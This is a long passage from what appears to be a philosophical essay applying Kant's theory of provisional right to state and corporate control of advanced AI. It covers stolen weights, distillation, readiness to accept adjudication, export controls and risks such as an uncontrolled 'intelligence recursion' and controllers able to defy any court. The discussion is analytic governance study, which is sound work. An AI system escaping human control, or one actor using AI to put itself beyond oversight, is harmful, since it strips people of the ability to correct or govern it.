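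Kant tolerates false statements as a matter of law, because the listener can decide whether to believe them. He makes an exception for a falsehood that directly infringes someone's right, such as pretending that a contract exists in order to deprive someone of what is theirs. A laboratory that opens accounts under invented identities to get answers the owner has refused to sell it comes close to that example, because it uses the owner's machines on terms the owner never offered.

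If the allegations are true, Moonshot wronged Anthropic and can't expect Anthropic to respect what it gained by doing so. But a company in Brazil lost nothing, so Moonshot's claim to its own machines would be as good against that company as before. Anthropic also says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. That might give everyone a reason to worry about the models, but the objection is to their danger and would be the same if Moonshot had built them without help.

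SenseTime's case is less clear. The Free Press Journal reports Anthropic's allegation that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from outside vendors. Anthropic's terms of service bind only those who accepted them, and a buyer of transcripts may never have done so. But if SenseTime knew that the vendors had obtained the transcripts by fraud, it could hardly claim to have acquired them in good faith.

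Developers face similar complaints about their training data. Playtech reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books used in training, and that Sony and Warner have sued it over tens of thousands of musical compositions. A settlement ends a dispute without establishing that anyone broke the law. If a court found that a developer had used the works unlawfully, the authors would have a claim against the developer, and the court would decide whether the developer had to pay them or stop using the model. B's government couldn't use their complaint to justify breaking into the developer's machines. The developer couldn't ask for the delay that Kant allows with provinces, because it acted within a civil condition, so it would have to stop the illegal use unless the court allowed more time.

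These disputes do limit the objections a developer can make to distillation. Given innate equality, a developer that thinks it may learn from other people's writing without their consent can't object merely because a rival learns from its model's writing. It can still object to the rival's use of invented identities, if it didn't use any itself.

Theft of secrets is easier to judge. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that American prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television to capture confidential talks about the company's technology. If a rival had knowingly used such recordings, OpenAI would have a complaint against it, which an American court could hear if the rival were American. But neither this charge nor the accusations of distillation concern the copying of weights, which is the most serious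 kind of wrongful acquisition, so they offer no precedent for it.

### If half the lead came from copied weights

Suppose that, a year before the running case begins, A's developer broke into the network of B's developer, copied its model weights and continued training from them. The work this saved accounts for four and a half months of A's current nine-month lead. A's government learned of the break-in afterwards and let the developer keep the copy.

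The break-in affects A's standing to demand that particular parties leave its machines alone. It does not cut A's claim in half, because A never had a right to the lead that it could partly forfeit, and nobody could separate the copied part of the system from the rest.

B has the strongest complaint. A's developer used B's machines without consent, and A now wants B to stay out of A's machines. A has denied B the assurance it now asks of B, so A can't use a provisional claim to protect the system from B until A has repaired the wrong. If B's intelligence service breaks in during month 2 to erase the copied weights and whatever A trained from them, A has no complaint based on provisional right. B still may not injure the developer's staff, and the wrong done to B gives it no right to seize A's data centres.

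B might go further and claim the whole system, citing Kant's rule in §17 that whoever works on another person's land loses the labour to the owner. This argument fails for B as it did for A, because weights are not property in Kant's sense and the later training changed A's drives, not B's.

The other 40 states suffered no break-in, and any duty they have to leave A's machines alone doesn't disappear because A wronged someone else. They do have a new reason to doubt A's assurances, and may want more than its word. If the developer had instead stolen the chips themselves from a factory in B, the factory's right to the chips would hold against whoever had them, so A would have no claim to them against anyone, including the other 40 states.

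If the weights had been copied from another developer in A, that developer could sue in A's courts. B and the other states would have no complaint of their own about the copying, and A's claim against them would depend on other grounds.

A may ask to keep the system for a time, as Kant lets a prince keep a province. But A can't meet Kant's condition that people everywhere thought the acquisition lawful, since A would certainly call it theft if B did the same. Kant also forbids states to spy, even in war, because spying destroys the trust needed for a later peace. A laboratory would have a better case for being given time if it had distilled a foreign model openly, when no common rule forbade it and most of the industry did the same.

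There may still be a good reason not to switch A's system off tomorrow. Hospitals in several countries may depend on it, and their patients did nothing wrong. A could fairly ask for a few weeks for the hospitals to move to an alternative. Because that delay would be for the patients' sake, it wouldn't allow A to spend those weeks training a successor from the same weights.

Restoration is also harder to define here than it is for a province. B still has its original weights, and deleting A's copy wouldn't give B back the four and a half months. A could pause its training for that long, share what it learned, or pay B. But A and B may disagree about whether any of these is too little or too much, and neither has the authority to decide for both.

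## Whether the controller is ready to submit to public authority

A and B could agree to let someone else decide how much A owes for the copied weights. On the conditional reading of provisional right, A has no provisional claim unless it is willing to agree to this, even if it built its system honestly and long before anyone else.

### How readiness breaks the tie

In the dispute at 6:257, neither the holder nor the people who want to push him out have authority over the other side. Kant sides with the holder because only the holder is prepared (*bereit*) for a civil condition. His decision doesn't depend on who is stronger, who has worked harder or who has more supporters.

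Being ready to submit to a judge changes what a person is claiming. If Ruth is prepared to go before one, she is telling Karl that she thinks the strip of scrub is hers but that her opinion doesn't settle the matter, whereas if she isn't prepared to, she is telling him that it does. Kant calls the second kind of claim a pretension, a word he also uses for philosophical claims that go beyond what reason can establish. In both uses, it means assuming an authority one doesn't have. Two settlers could therefore stake out similar fields on the same day and only one of them have a provisional right, because the other wasn't prepared to go before a judge.

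Kant would have had no reason to rank the holder above his opponents if a claim prepared for a civil condition simply by giving a future court something to rule on, or by having defects that only a court could remedy. On this weaker reading, Ruth's stakes would prepare for a civil condition, but so would every other claim to land, including that of a settler who meant to resist any court by force. The opponents' claims would give a court just as much to do as the holder's.

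Readiness to submit to public authority can't make a claim valid if it fails an earlier test. If Karl had pulled up Ruth's stakes and put in his own, offering to go before a judge wouldn't make the field his, though he would be right to offer.

### What a willing claimant does

Defenders of the conditional reading look for two outward signs of readiness. Before a claimant uses force, she must invite her opponent to take their dispute to a public institution, and she must accept the same offer from her opponent. She doesn't have to seek out disputes. Kant presumes that people have wronged nobody until they do something that affects others' rights, and Ruth likewise counts as ready until her conduct in a dispute shows otherwise.

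That presumption wouldn't protect an AI controller for long. Ruth has one neighbour and might never quarrel with him, but a system that can affect people in every country will probably cause a dispute as soon as other governments learn what it can do. The controller can't rely on having said nothing after that.

The offer must also cover what the parties are arguing about. If Karl says that nobody owns the scrub, and Ruth offers to let a judge decide whether her fence is safe, she hasn't offered to settle their dispute. Similarly, a developer that lets outsiders judge how carefully it tests its models hasn't let anyone judge whether it should control them.

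### Motives and assurance

Kant's own account of right seems to rule out a test of willingness. Kant says that I can be indifferent to another person's freedom, or even wish to infringe it, without wronging that person, so long as I don't act on the wish. Ruth's willingness to face a judge seems to be an inner attitude of the same kind.

But Kant doesn't exclude every fact about people's minds. He distinguishes negligent from deliberate wrongdoing, as courts do, though he excludes the deeper motive from questions of right. He explains that a creditor's right is a right to force the debtor to pay, and doesn't depend on making him feel that he ought to. A debtor who pays only because he fears the bailiff has still paid. Ruth would likewise be ready to submit if she went to court grudgingly, hoping to win, and obeyed the ruling only because she feared the constable.

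Critics often accuse AI companies of asking for regulation to get publicity or to burden their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that people have accused his company of hype and regulatory capture. Even if they are right, Anthropic might still be willing to submit to public authority. Sincere worry about AI wouldn't show that it is willing, since someone can worry a great deal about humanity and still insist on making all the decisions himself.

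Karl can still complain that Ruth's willingness gives him only weak assurance. But he can check whether she invites him to see a judge, and if she breaks her word, he loses a harvest, which he can try to get back next year.

B's stronger complaint is that, if A's system could switch off B's power grid, B might discover too late that A had never meant to accept a ruling. A has no complete answer to this, but it can reduce the problem by taking steps now that it would find hard to reverse. Kant doesn't say that a more dangerous holding requires better evidence of readiness, but this seems to follow from his view that nobody has to keep off another's possessions without equal assurance in return. Assurances are hardly equal if only one side would lose everything by relying on the other's.

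### Evidence that an observer could check

The two outward signs suggest what to look for in a controller of advanced AI, though Kant gives no list of evidence for readiness.

| Evidence | What would support readiness | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Response to unwelcome rulings | The controller obeys decisions that cost it something, and appeals only in ways open to both sides | It obeys only the decisions that suit it |
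| Access for outsiders | Inspectors it did not choose can see its machines and records and report to the authority | It withholds whatever bears on the dispute |
| Commitments that bind successors | A treaty, statute or contract that the next government or chief executive cannot cancel alone | A promise that lasts only as long as the person who made it stays in office |
| No veto over a transfer | Shareholders, directors and officials have agreed to hand over control if the authority orders it | Any one of them can block the order |

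The controller's response to unwelcome rulings is the best evidence of its readiness, since almost anyone will accept a ruling in their own favour. There may be no rulings yet, in which case an observer has to rely on other evidence.

Vetoes matter because a controller usually consists of many people. A chief executive may sincerely promise to hand over a system, but her promise is worth little if the board can dismiss her for trying to hand it over. A head of government may face a similar problem with the legislature.

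A weakness in one row needn't mean the controller has failed the test. For example, some constitutions don't let a government bind the next one completely, so a treaty that a later government could renounce may be the most such a state can offer. But a controller fails if it uses force against a rival that has offered to go before a judge. It also fails if it promises to obey every ruling except those that threaten its vital interests, because it would then decide for itself which rulings to obey.

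### Supporting a law and accepting a judge

In 2026, AI developers said a great deal in favour of regulation, but much of it doesn't show whether they would accept a public authority's judgment over the AI they control. A developer can support regulation in general and still resist it when it applies to its own systems.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Signing an open letter is weak evidence of readiness, since it doesn't put its signers under anyone's authority. Amodei linked to the letter in his September essay, where he argued that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting progress.

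Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic was committing itself to the first step. It made no commitment on its own to the other two, which depend on other companies and governments.

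Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that independent evaluators were a great idea and "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also supported Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under this suggestion, each company would keep its most advanced systems and decide for itself when to release them.

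Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety rules. On 30 November the company published a longer statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

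Altman says that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the standards would come from agreement among the laboratories, with no specific role for governments. The statement doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check.

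Such an agreement might make AI much safer. In Kant's terms, however, it would be like the ten families' agreement to honour one another's fences, which doesn't bind an eleventh family. It also wouldn't give the public a judge. OpenAI's September proposal for national rules does better in this respect, because a legislature has authority over people who never agreed to the rules.

Amodei published a second essay on the same day, and he wants the law to do more. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he had already asked in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft to pass inspections. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in November he proposed letting a public authority stop a company from training or using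 a model, even internally. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the authority could extend the wait.

These powers would cover Anthropic's own unreleased systems, so here Amodei is asking for a judge over what his company holds. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the regulations. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

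But Anthropic already has to obey American law, so its support for a stricter law is evidence of how it would behave at home. It is much weaker evidence for B's real-world counterparts. An American agency couldn't settle a dispute between the United States and China, because it would belong to one of the parties. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, but also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the United States should maintain its export controls.

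He may be right about both. A can pass Kant's test without selling chips to B or giving up the belief that A would use AI better. But if B disputes that belief, A must let someone else rule on it, and coordination between governments that are each free to withdraw would not require A to do that.

### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic has partly met its commitment on evaluators. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have.

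METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how the models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that carries out narrower reviews, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI had made a matching pledge but had not yet fulfilled it in mid-October.

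METR's access is useful evidence of openness, because Anthropic can no longer control everything the public learns about its systems. But six people may not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with what they receive. thezvi argues that developers have not delivered full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

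*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision. The two differ in authority as well as in number of staff. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic itself also chose METR. METR is therefore more like a witness than a judge. Its testimony would be valuable to a future court if the company couldn't suppress it, but allowing that testimony doesn't commit the company to obeying the court.

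Both companies have also slowed some of their work. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve its protection of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Mynavi News reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others are to follow. Anthropic is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after a new leading model finishes training before using it for research on making the next generation more capable. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit.

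These delays show restraint but not submission. If Ruth leaves the disputed scrub unploughed for a season, she is being considerate, but she still decides when to start ploughing. In January, Anthropic will decide whether its own safety improvements are good enough for training to begin. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would make that judgement too.

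A company can also abandon limits it has set for itself. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, which implies that some are not yet formal. Until they are, the company could drop them under its current chief executive or a new one, as it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

Anthropic's shareholders are a further complication. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. The warnings make it harder for shareholders to say that a six-week delay surprised them. But a shareholder who accepts that safety may reduce profits hasn't agreed to give up control of the models if an international authority orders it. Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, also allows its directors to weigh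 a public purpose against profit but doesn't oblige them to hand anything over.

There is less evidence about how developers respond to unwelcome rulings, and the European AI Office's questions had not yet led to one. *Страх от загуба на контрол* mentions a lawsuit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. If the companies lost, an observer could learn more from whether they obeyed than from anything they have published about regulation.

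### The governments behind the developers

Even a willing developer can't submit its system to an international authority if its government forbids it. For claims against other countries, the government's attitude therefore matters more than the developer's, and the American president has spoken against restraint. In mid-September, Axios reported Donald Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In late September, he said the United States was not going to put on the brakes. He signed the White House accord a few days later, on 29 September, and vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

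A government could reject every limit on the pace of AI development and still let an impartial court hear complaints from other countries. But Trump's remark about a strong president is hard to reconcile with readiness to submit to public authority, because it implies that one government's judgement is sufficient for everyone AI affects. The Chinese government could say the same about its own president, and neither government would have given the other a reason to agree.

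Washington's dialogue with Beijing is some evidence of readiness to submit to public authority. A state that will discuss incidents and testing may later accept a common inspector, and Xi's call for coordination is also compatible with one. But neither government has in doing so said whose decision it would accept if they disagreed, and they already have a dispute, since the United States has accused Chinese companies of copying American models. To defend its systems by appeal to provisional right, either country would first have to offer the other a hearing before a body that both could accept.

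### When no authority is on offer

A controller could promise to obey an international authority if one existed, but that promise requires nothing of it while there is no such authority. Yet if readiness required an existing court, nobody could have a provisional right in a state of nature, which has no court. So a controller must be able to show readiness before there is a court, and showing it must take more than a promise.

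Amodei faces a similar problem with domestic law. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should work together on voluntary standards while legislators act. That is sensible, but standards only set rules for conduct, and someone must still decide disputes over whether they have been met.

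Ruth could tell Karl in the spring that she will take any dispute to the first judge they can both reach. Until they can reach one, she could offer to let a traveller they both trust decide. The traveller would have authority only because Ruth and Karl had agreed to it, so they would still be in a state of nature. But if he awarded the scrub to Karl and Ruth moved her stakes, Karl would have good evidence that she could accept a decision she disliked.

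In month 1 of the running case, A could make a similar offer to every state. It could publish the questions it would let an outside panel decide, including whether it should keep sole control of the system, and explain how each side would help choose the panel. It could also say what it would do if it lost, and have its legislature approve the offer so a new government couldn't quietly withdraw it.

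A standing offer would also help with timing. If B's intelligence service breaks into the developer's network in month 2, it may copy the weights within minutes, leaving A no time to draft an invitation. If the offer had been open since month 1, A could fairly say that B had a way to bring its complaint and chose to break in instead.

Controllers could still abuse the test by declaring themselves ready for a proper authority and then rejecting every actual proposal as improper. Sometimes they would be right to object. If B appointed all the judges, for example, the judges would only impose B's will, and rejecting them wouldn't show that A was unwilling to submit to public authority. An observer should ask whether A says what changes would satisfy it, and whether it would accept the same terms if B had the lead.

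Suppose A objects to the month 4 proposal because the 41 governments would appoint all the inspectors, and suggests that half come from states that have taken neither side. A could still be ready to submit to public authority. But if A demands that the authority act only by unanimous vote, with A among the voters, then even if its diplomats call this a counterproposal, it amounts to a refusal, because A would keep a veto over every ruling about itself.

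A could also keep making reasonable suggestions until it no longer needed B's agreement. By month 4 A has had the advantage for months, and each further month of talks may make B's agreement matter less to it. A could answer this suspicion by agreeing that if the talks failed by a set date, an outsider would choose between the two sides' last proposals. If A wouldn't accept any deadline or any outsider, B would have good reason to doubt that A ever meant to submit.

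## What a provisional holder of advanced AI may and may not do

If A agrees to a deadline and to an outsider's choice, and its claim passes the other three tests, then on the conditional reading any state that refuses adjudication must leave A's machines alone. That doesn't settle what A itself may do with the system in the meantime. Kant grants provisional holders several permissions, but he was thinking mainly of land, so we have to infer how each applies to AI.

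| Permission | What Kant says | What we can infer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and use the thing | Whoever disturbs the first occupant's use wrongs him (§6) | A may run the system on its own machines for its own purposes |
| Exclude others | The holder may keep off anyone who refuses to enter a civil condition (§9) | A may keep such states off its machines, but may not stop them building their own |
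| Resist interference | The holder rightfully resists those who disturb his possession (§9) | A may throw intruders out of its network |
| Press others to enter a civil condition | The holder may compel those who dispute his possession (§8), and anyone may compel another person (§44) | A may argue, bargain and set conditions, but probably may not force other states |

### Keeping, using and defending the system

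Kant lets the provisional holder use the thing as well as guard it, because a usable thing would otherwise be "practically annihilated" as far as its use is concerned (§9). Ruth doesn't have to leave her field fallow until a judge reaches the valley. Likewise, A doesn't have to switch off its system while it waits for an authority. It may use the system for medical research or writing advertisements, because right doesn't concern people's purposes.

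A may use the system freely unless the use interferes with what belongs to others. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein gives the example of a fox's owner, who may give the fox to anyone she likes but may not dump its rotting carcass on somebody else's land. A may use its system to search A's own software for flaws, but A needs a foreign bank's permission before using the system to try to get into the bank's servers.

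Kant doesn't say how much force a holder may use against people who disturb his possession. But since he allows force only to remove a hindrance to freedom, the holder should use no more than that requires. If B's agents enter the developer's network in month 2, A may remove them and cut the connection, but it may not go into the network of B's developer and wipe the computers there. In §56 Kant says that a state that takes reprisals without first seeking reparation peacefully gives the other side a right to go to war. So A should ask B to repair the damage before doing anything to B's machines.

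A might answer that B, having broken into A's network, can hardly complain when A does the same. Kant partly agrees. In §42 he imagines an army that accepts the surrender of a fortress and then mistreats the garrison as it marches out. That army can't complain if it later suffers the same treatment. But he thinks such conduct is still wrong in the highest degree, because it hands everything over to violence. If A broke into B's network in return, B might have no complaint, but every other state would have a reason to trust A less.

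### Whether A may force others into a legal order

The permission to compel others to enter a civil condition is much more dangerous. In the corollary to §8, Kant reasons that if people can own external things at all, a holder must be allowed to compel anyone who disputes his possession to enter a civil constitution with him. In §44 he extends the permission beyond disputes over possession, arguing that anyone may use force to bring another person out of the state of nature and under public law, because even well-disposed people there have no competent judge when they disagree. He adds in §42 that nobody has to wait for an actual attack before using such force.

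A government with the world's most powerful AI system could use this to excuse a great deal. The system can affect people everywhere, and the government shares no court with most of them. It could conclude that it may use the system to force the whole world under one law.

That conclusion doesn't follow, even if we apply §44 to states. Kant allows the holder to make others enter a civil condition along with himself, so A would have to come under the new law on the same terms as everyone else. In lectures that Ripstein quotes, Kant tells each person to leave judging to the judge and to "give up your power with which you could force the other". A would therefore have to put the system that let it compel the others under the new authority. If A kept the system back, the other states would have left the state of nature only to be ruled by A.

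The permission also applies only against those who refuse law. If Karl is willing to go before a judge, but not the one Ruth prefers, she may not force him to go before hers. Kant doesn't discuss this case, but his reason for allowing force no longer applies once both of them accept that someone else should decide. This is true even if Ruth's judge is better. As Ripstein points out, nobody is entitled to force a person into an arrangement merely because it benefits him.

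Kant holds that people have a duty to obey the existing legislative power whatever its origin, and shouldn't inquire too closely into how it arose. He is telling people who already live under law not to destroy it, rather than telling anyone how to gain power. A government therefore can't use this duty to justify conquering everyone, though it might reason that nobody would have a right to object afterwards if it gave them a tolerable constitution. Kant rejects a similar excuse for founding colonies by force. The conquered people might have to obey the government's courts even though it had no right to conquer them.

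### Companies, states and coalitions

States have a further protection against compulsion. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:355–356), Kant says that natural law requires individuals in a lawless condition to leave it, but that the law of nations doesn't require the same of states. Because states already have a legal constitution, others no longer have a right to force them into a wider one. B's citizens, for example, already have courts, and if A broke up B's government to bring them under a world authority, they might end up with neither. Kant also forbids states to interfere by force with one another's constitutions. He allows outsiders to help one side after a state has split in two, because he thinks the result is anarchy and no longer a state.

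The Doctrine of Right is less clear. In §53 Kant says that the right that applies after war aims to constrain states to leave the state of war and found a common constitution. This sounds like the compulsion he had ruled out two years earlier. But he then describes a league that its members can dissolve (§54) and a congress that every neighbouring state is free to join (§61). Forcing a state into a league it was free to leave would make little sense. The exemption for states therefore probably survives in the later book, and A may not force B into a common constitution.

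The exemption doesn't allow B to threaten its neighbours. At 8:349, Kant says I may compel someone near me either to enter a civil condition with me or to leave my neighbourhood. No state can move out of reach of an AI system on the internet, but the system's controller can disconnect it. So if B's system threatened A and B rejected every common authority, A might be entitled to insist that B remove the threat, without insisting that B accept one. This is an inference from Kant's two options, and it would give B the same claim against A.

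A company can't rely on §44 against states. Its owners and staff already live under public law, and their government deals with other governments on their behalf. A developer that used its system to force its own government into a treaty would attack an existing civil condition. If it attacked a foreign government, it would drag the country's citizens into a conflict they hadn't approved. In §55 Kant requires citizens to consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war. He rejects the argument that a ruler may send his subjects to war because they owe their large numbers to the state. So even A's president would need the legislature's consent before using the system as a weapon of war.

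A coalition is stronger than one state but has no more authority over outsiders. Ripstein notes that a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it. None of the 41 governments can make law for A, so they have no such power to transfer to a joint body. Kant allows states to form alliances for defence but not for aggression (§59).

In §60 Kant allows other states to go further against what he calls an unjust enemy, a state whose declared policy would make peace impossible if every state adopted it, as when it breaks public treaties. Other states may unite to take away its power to act this way, but they may not divide its territory, because its people keep their right to form a state. A would come close to this description if it announced that it would use its system to rule other countries and would never accept a judge, but not if it merely turned down one badly designed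 authority.

### What the holder must leave for others to decide

A provisional holder's permissions depend on its holding the system in preparation for a civil condition, so they can't include acts that would prevent that condition or perform its functions before it exists. Kant doesn't list such acts, and most of the following limits are inferences.

A can't permanently settle who owns what. According to Ripstein, no private person could have the power to end private disputes, and A is in the same position towards other states. A can't get round this by selling what it holds. In §39 Kant considers a man who unknowingly buys a stolen horse at market, and says that a buyer can't get more from the seller than the seller rightfully has. If A sold a data centre to an ally, the ally's claim against B would be as provisional as A's had been. A and its allies could also sign a treaty dividing the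 world's chips among themselves, but it would bind only them.

A also may not use the system in a way that leaves a later authority nothing to decide. The best support for this limit is §57, where Kant argues that even in war, when no law is in force, states must fight by principles that always leave it possible to get out of the state of nature. He therefore rules out wars of extermination and subjugation. He also forbids using assassins and poisoners or spreading false news, because these destroy the confidence that a lasting peace requires. If even a state at war must keep a legal order possible, a state that merely holds something in anticipation of one can hardly be free to prevent that order.

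A provisional holder may do some things it can't undo, since almost any use of a thing changes something permanently. Ruth may eat the barley from the disputed strip because a judge could still award Karl the land. If she sold the topsoil, the judge could award him only the stripped land and some compensation. With AI, even compensation might not come, because a controller that had become strong enough to defy every court could refuse to pay.

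A may use the system but may not endanger people with it, since their innate right is never provisional. It is hard to say how much risk this allows. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, recalls that some scientists feared the first atomic device would ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what risk was acceptable, and Compton put the limit at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to keep close to Compton's limit with AI, but they fear that governments in a race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control.

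Compton set a strict limit, but he set it for everyone on earth without their authorization. Kant gives no figure for acceptable risk, but innate equality suggests that, before any authority exists, A could test a risk by asking whether it would object if B ran the same risk with A's citizens. A could pass that test and still run too great a risk, because a reckless government might not mind recklessness in others.

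### Deploying a system

A may still do a good deal within these limits. It may use the system in its own hospitals, sell access to foreign customers who want it, and stop selling when its contracts allow.

Publishing the weights would end A's exclusive hold on the system, but nobody could recall the copies. A would also be deciding for every other state that the system should be available to anyone, including people who would use it to attack those states. A can instead give up its claim by deleting the weights, which would leave other states as free as before to build such a system or to agree that nobody should.

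Using the system to build its successor is more doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design each new generation. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think people would very probably lose control of a recursion at full speed. If people kept control, the state that ran it might gain lasting dominance over all the others.

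In either case a later authority would have little left to decide. If this account is right, A may let the system help its engineers, but may not start a full recursion before an authority exists. The objection would be weaker if progress soon levelled off. But A can't safely find out whether it would by trying, because nobody can test the later stages on a large scale without risking the disaster the test is meant to rule out.

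### Withholding a system, and export controls on chips

A may also keep the system to itself, and may have to if the system is dangerous. But suppose an epidemic breaks out in a country with no advanced AI, and A's system could design a vaccine within days. Kant would ordinarily treat helping as a matter of benevolence, which nobody may enforce. His right of hospitality may be a relevant exception, since it allows a country to turn away a peaceful foreigner only if this would not be fatal to him. Kant meant this for travellers, and extending it to every country in need of a vaccine would go far beyond what he wrote. Still, it shows that he didn't think people could always send others away to die merely because they had promised them nothing.

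Export controls on chips are a form of withholding. A's legislature has authority over A's companies, so it may forbid them to sell chips to B. In §62, Kant allows foreigners to propose trade without being treated as enemies for it, but A may decline, whether it fears what B would build or simply wants to stay ahead.

A may extend the controls beyond its borders by contract. If a factory in a third state needs A's machinery to make chips, A may sell it the machinery on condition that none of the chips go to B. But if the factory has promised nothing, A may not order it to refuse sales to B, because A would then be making law for people outside its authority. A's navy also may not seize the chips on their way to B.

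Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced chips, partly through features in the chips that report their location, to keep the chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. A may sell chips with such a feature to a buyer who knows about it. If A secretly installed a switch that let it turn off the chips it sold to B, it would be deceiving B about the sale and keeping power over machines it no longer owned. Terrorists have no complaint if somebody forcibly keeps the means of murder from them, but a small state whose government A merely dislikes does have one if A uses force to stop it from buying chips from others.

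### Fixing an AI's values for good

A may influence how its own models behave, as every developer does. But if A set the values of a system that governed important parts of people's lives and that nobody could later change, replace or switch off, A would be making law for everyone, including people who haven't been born.

Choosing better values wouldn't solve this. Suppose A built the system to enforce only Kant's own principle that each person's freedom must be able to coexist with everyone else's. Ruth and Karl both accept that principle and still disagree about the scrub. The system would settle their dispute and every later one by applying the principle however A's developer had trained it to, and nobody could appeal.

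Even a world legislature would probably have no right to give a machine its power to make law. In §52 Kant discusses a ruler who left the people to deal with his debts and so lost his sovereignty to their national assembly. Kant says that even if the assembly had tacitly promised to give the power back, the promise would be void, because a people can't sign away its power to make law. The same reasoning seems to rule out signing that power away to a machine.

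Some rules may seem worth making permanent, such as a refusal to help anyone create a plague. A provisional holder may train that refusal into its models as firmly as it can, provided that a later authority can still shut the models down and use others. That authority would decide whether to keep the rule, and it probably would.

### Disabling a rival's project

A might want to use its lead to stop B from catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A has no right to stop B in this way merely to protect its lead, because it never had a right to the lead. A may stop an attack in progress by B's system. It may also act if B's system is about to kill people, though doing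 so gives A no right to the system.

B has a better argument for disabling A's project because B is weaker, and §56 allows a weaker state to strike first against a formidable neighbour. Kant bases the balance of power between states on this right.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, however, Kant condemns such attacks. He argues that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the policy behind it, is inconsistent with publicity, for example because the policy could succeed only in secret. He then imagines small states that plan to combine against a growing neighbour before it has harmed them. If they announced the plan, the neighbour would attack first and could defeat their alliance by dividing them. He concludes that the plan is wrong because publicity would defeat it. In the same appendix, he criticises politicians who destroy peaceful states on the ground that those states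 will probably become dominant.

Kant may have changed his mind between 1795 and 1797, or the passages may be about different situations. He says that the publicity test settles such conflicts only if states have already agreed to keep the peace, because states with no lawful relation between them have no public rights. But §56 concerns states in a state of nature, which he says pursue their rights by war because they can't use a legal process, the only proper method.

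If Kant permits war in §56 because states have no legal process for settling their disputes, then state A, which has sole control of advanced AI, can weaken state B's case for attacking it. Suppose A has offered B a hearing before a panel that could order A to give up sole control. B then has something close to a legal process, and can't use the lack of one to justify bombing A's data centres. If A has offered nothing, §56 gives B a strong argument for attacking. Even then, B would have to fight by the rules of §57, so it could try to remove the threat but not to punish or subjugate A.

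### Deterrence by sabotage

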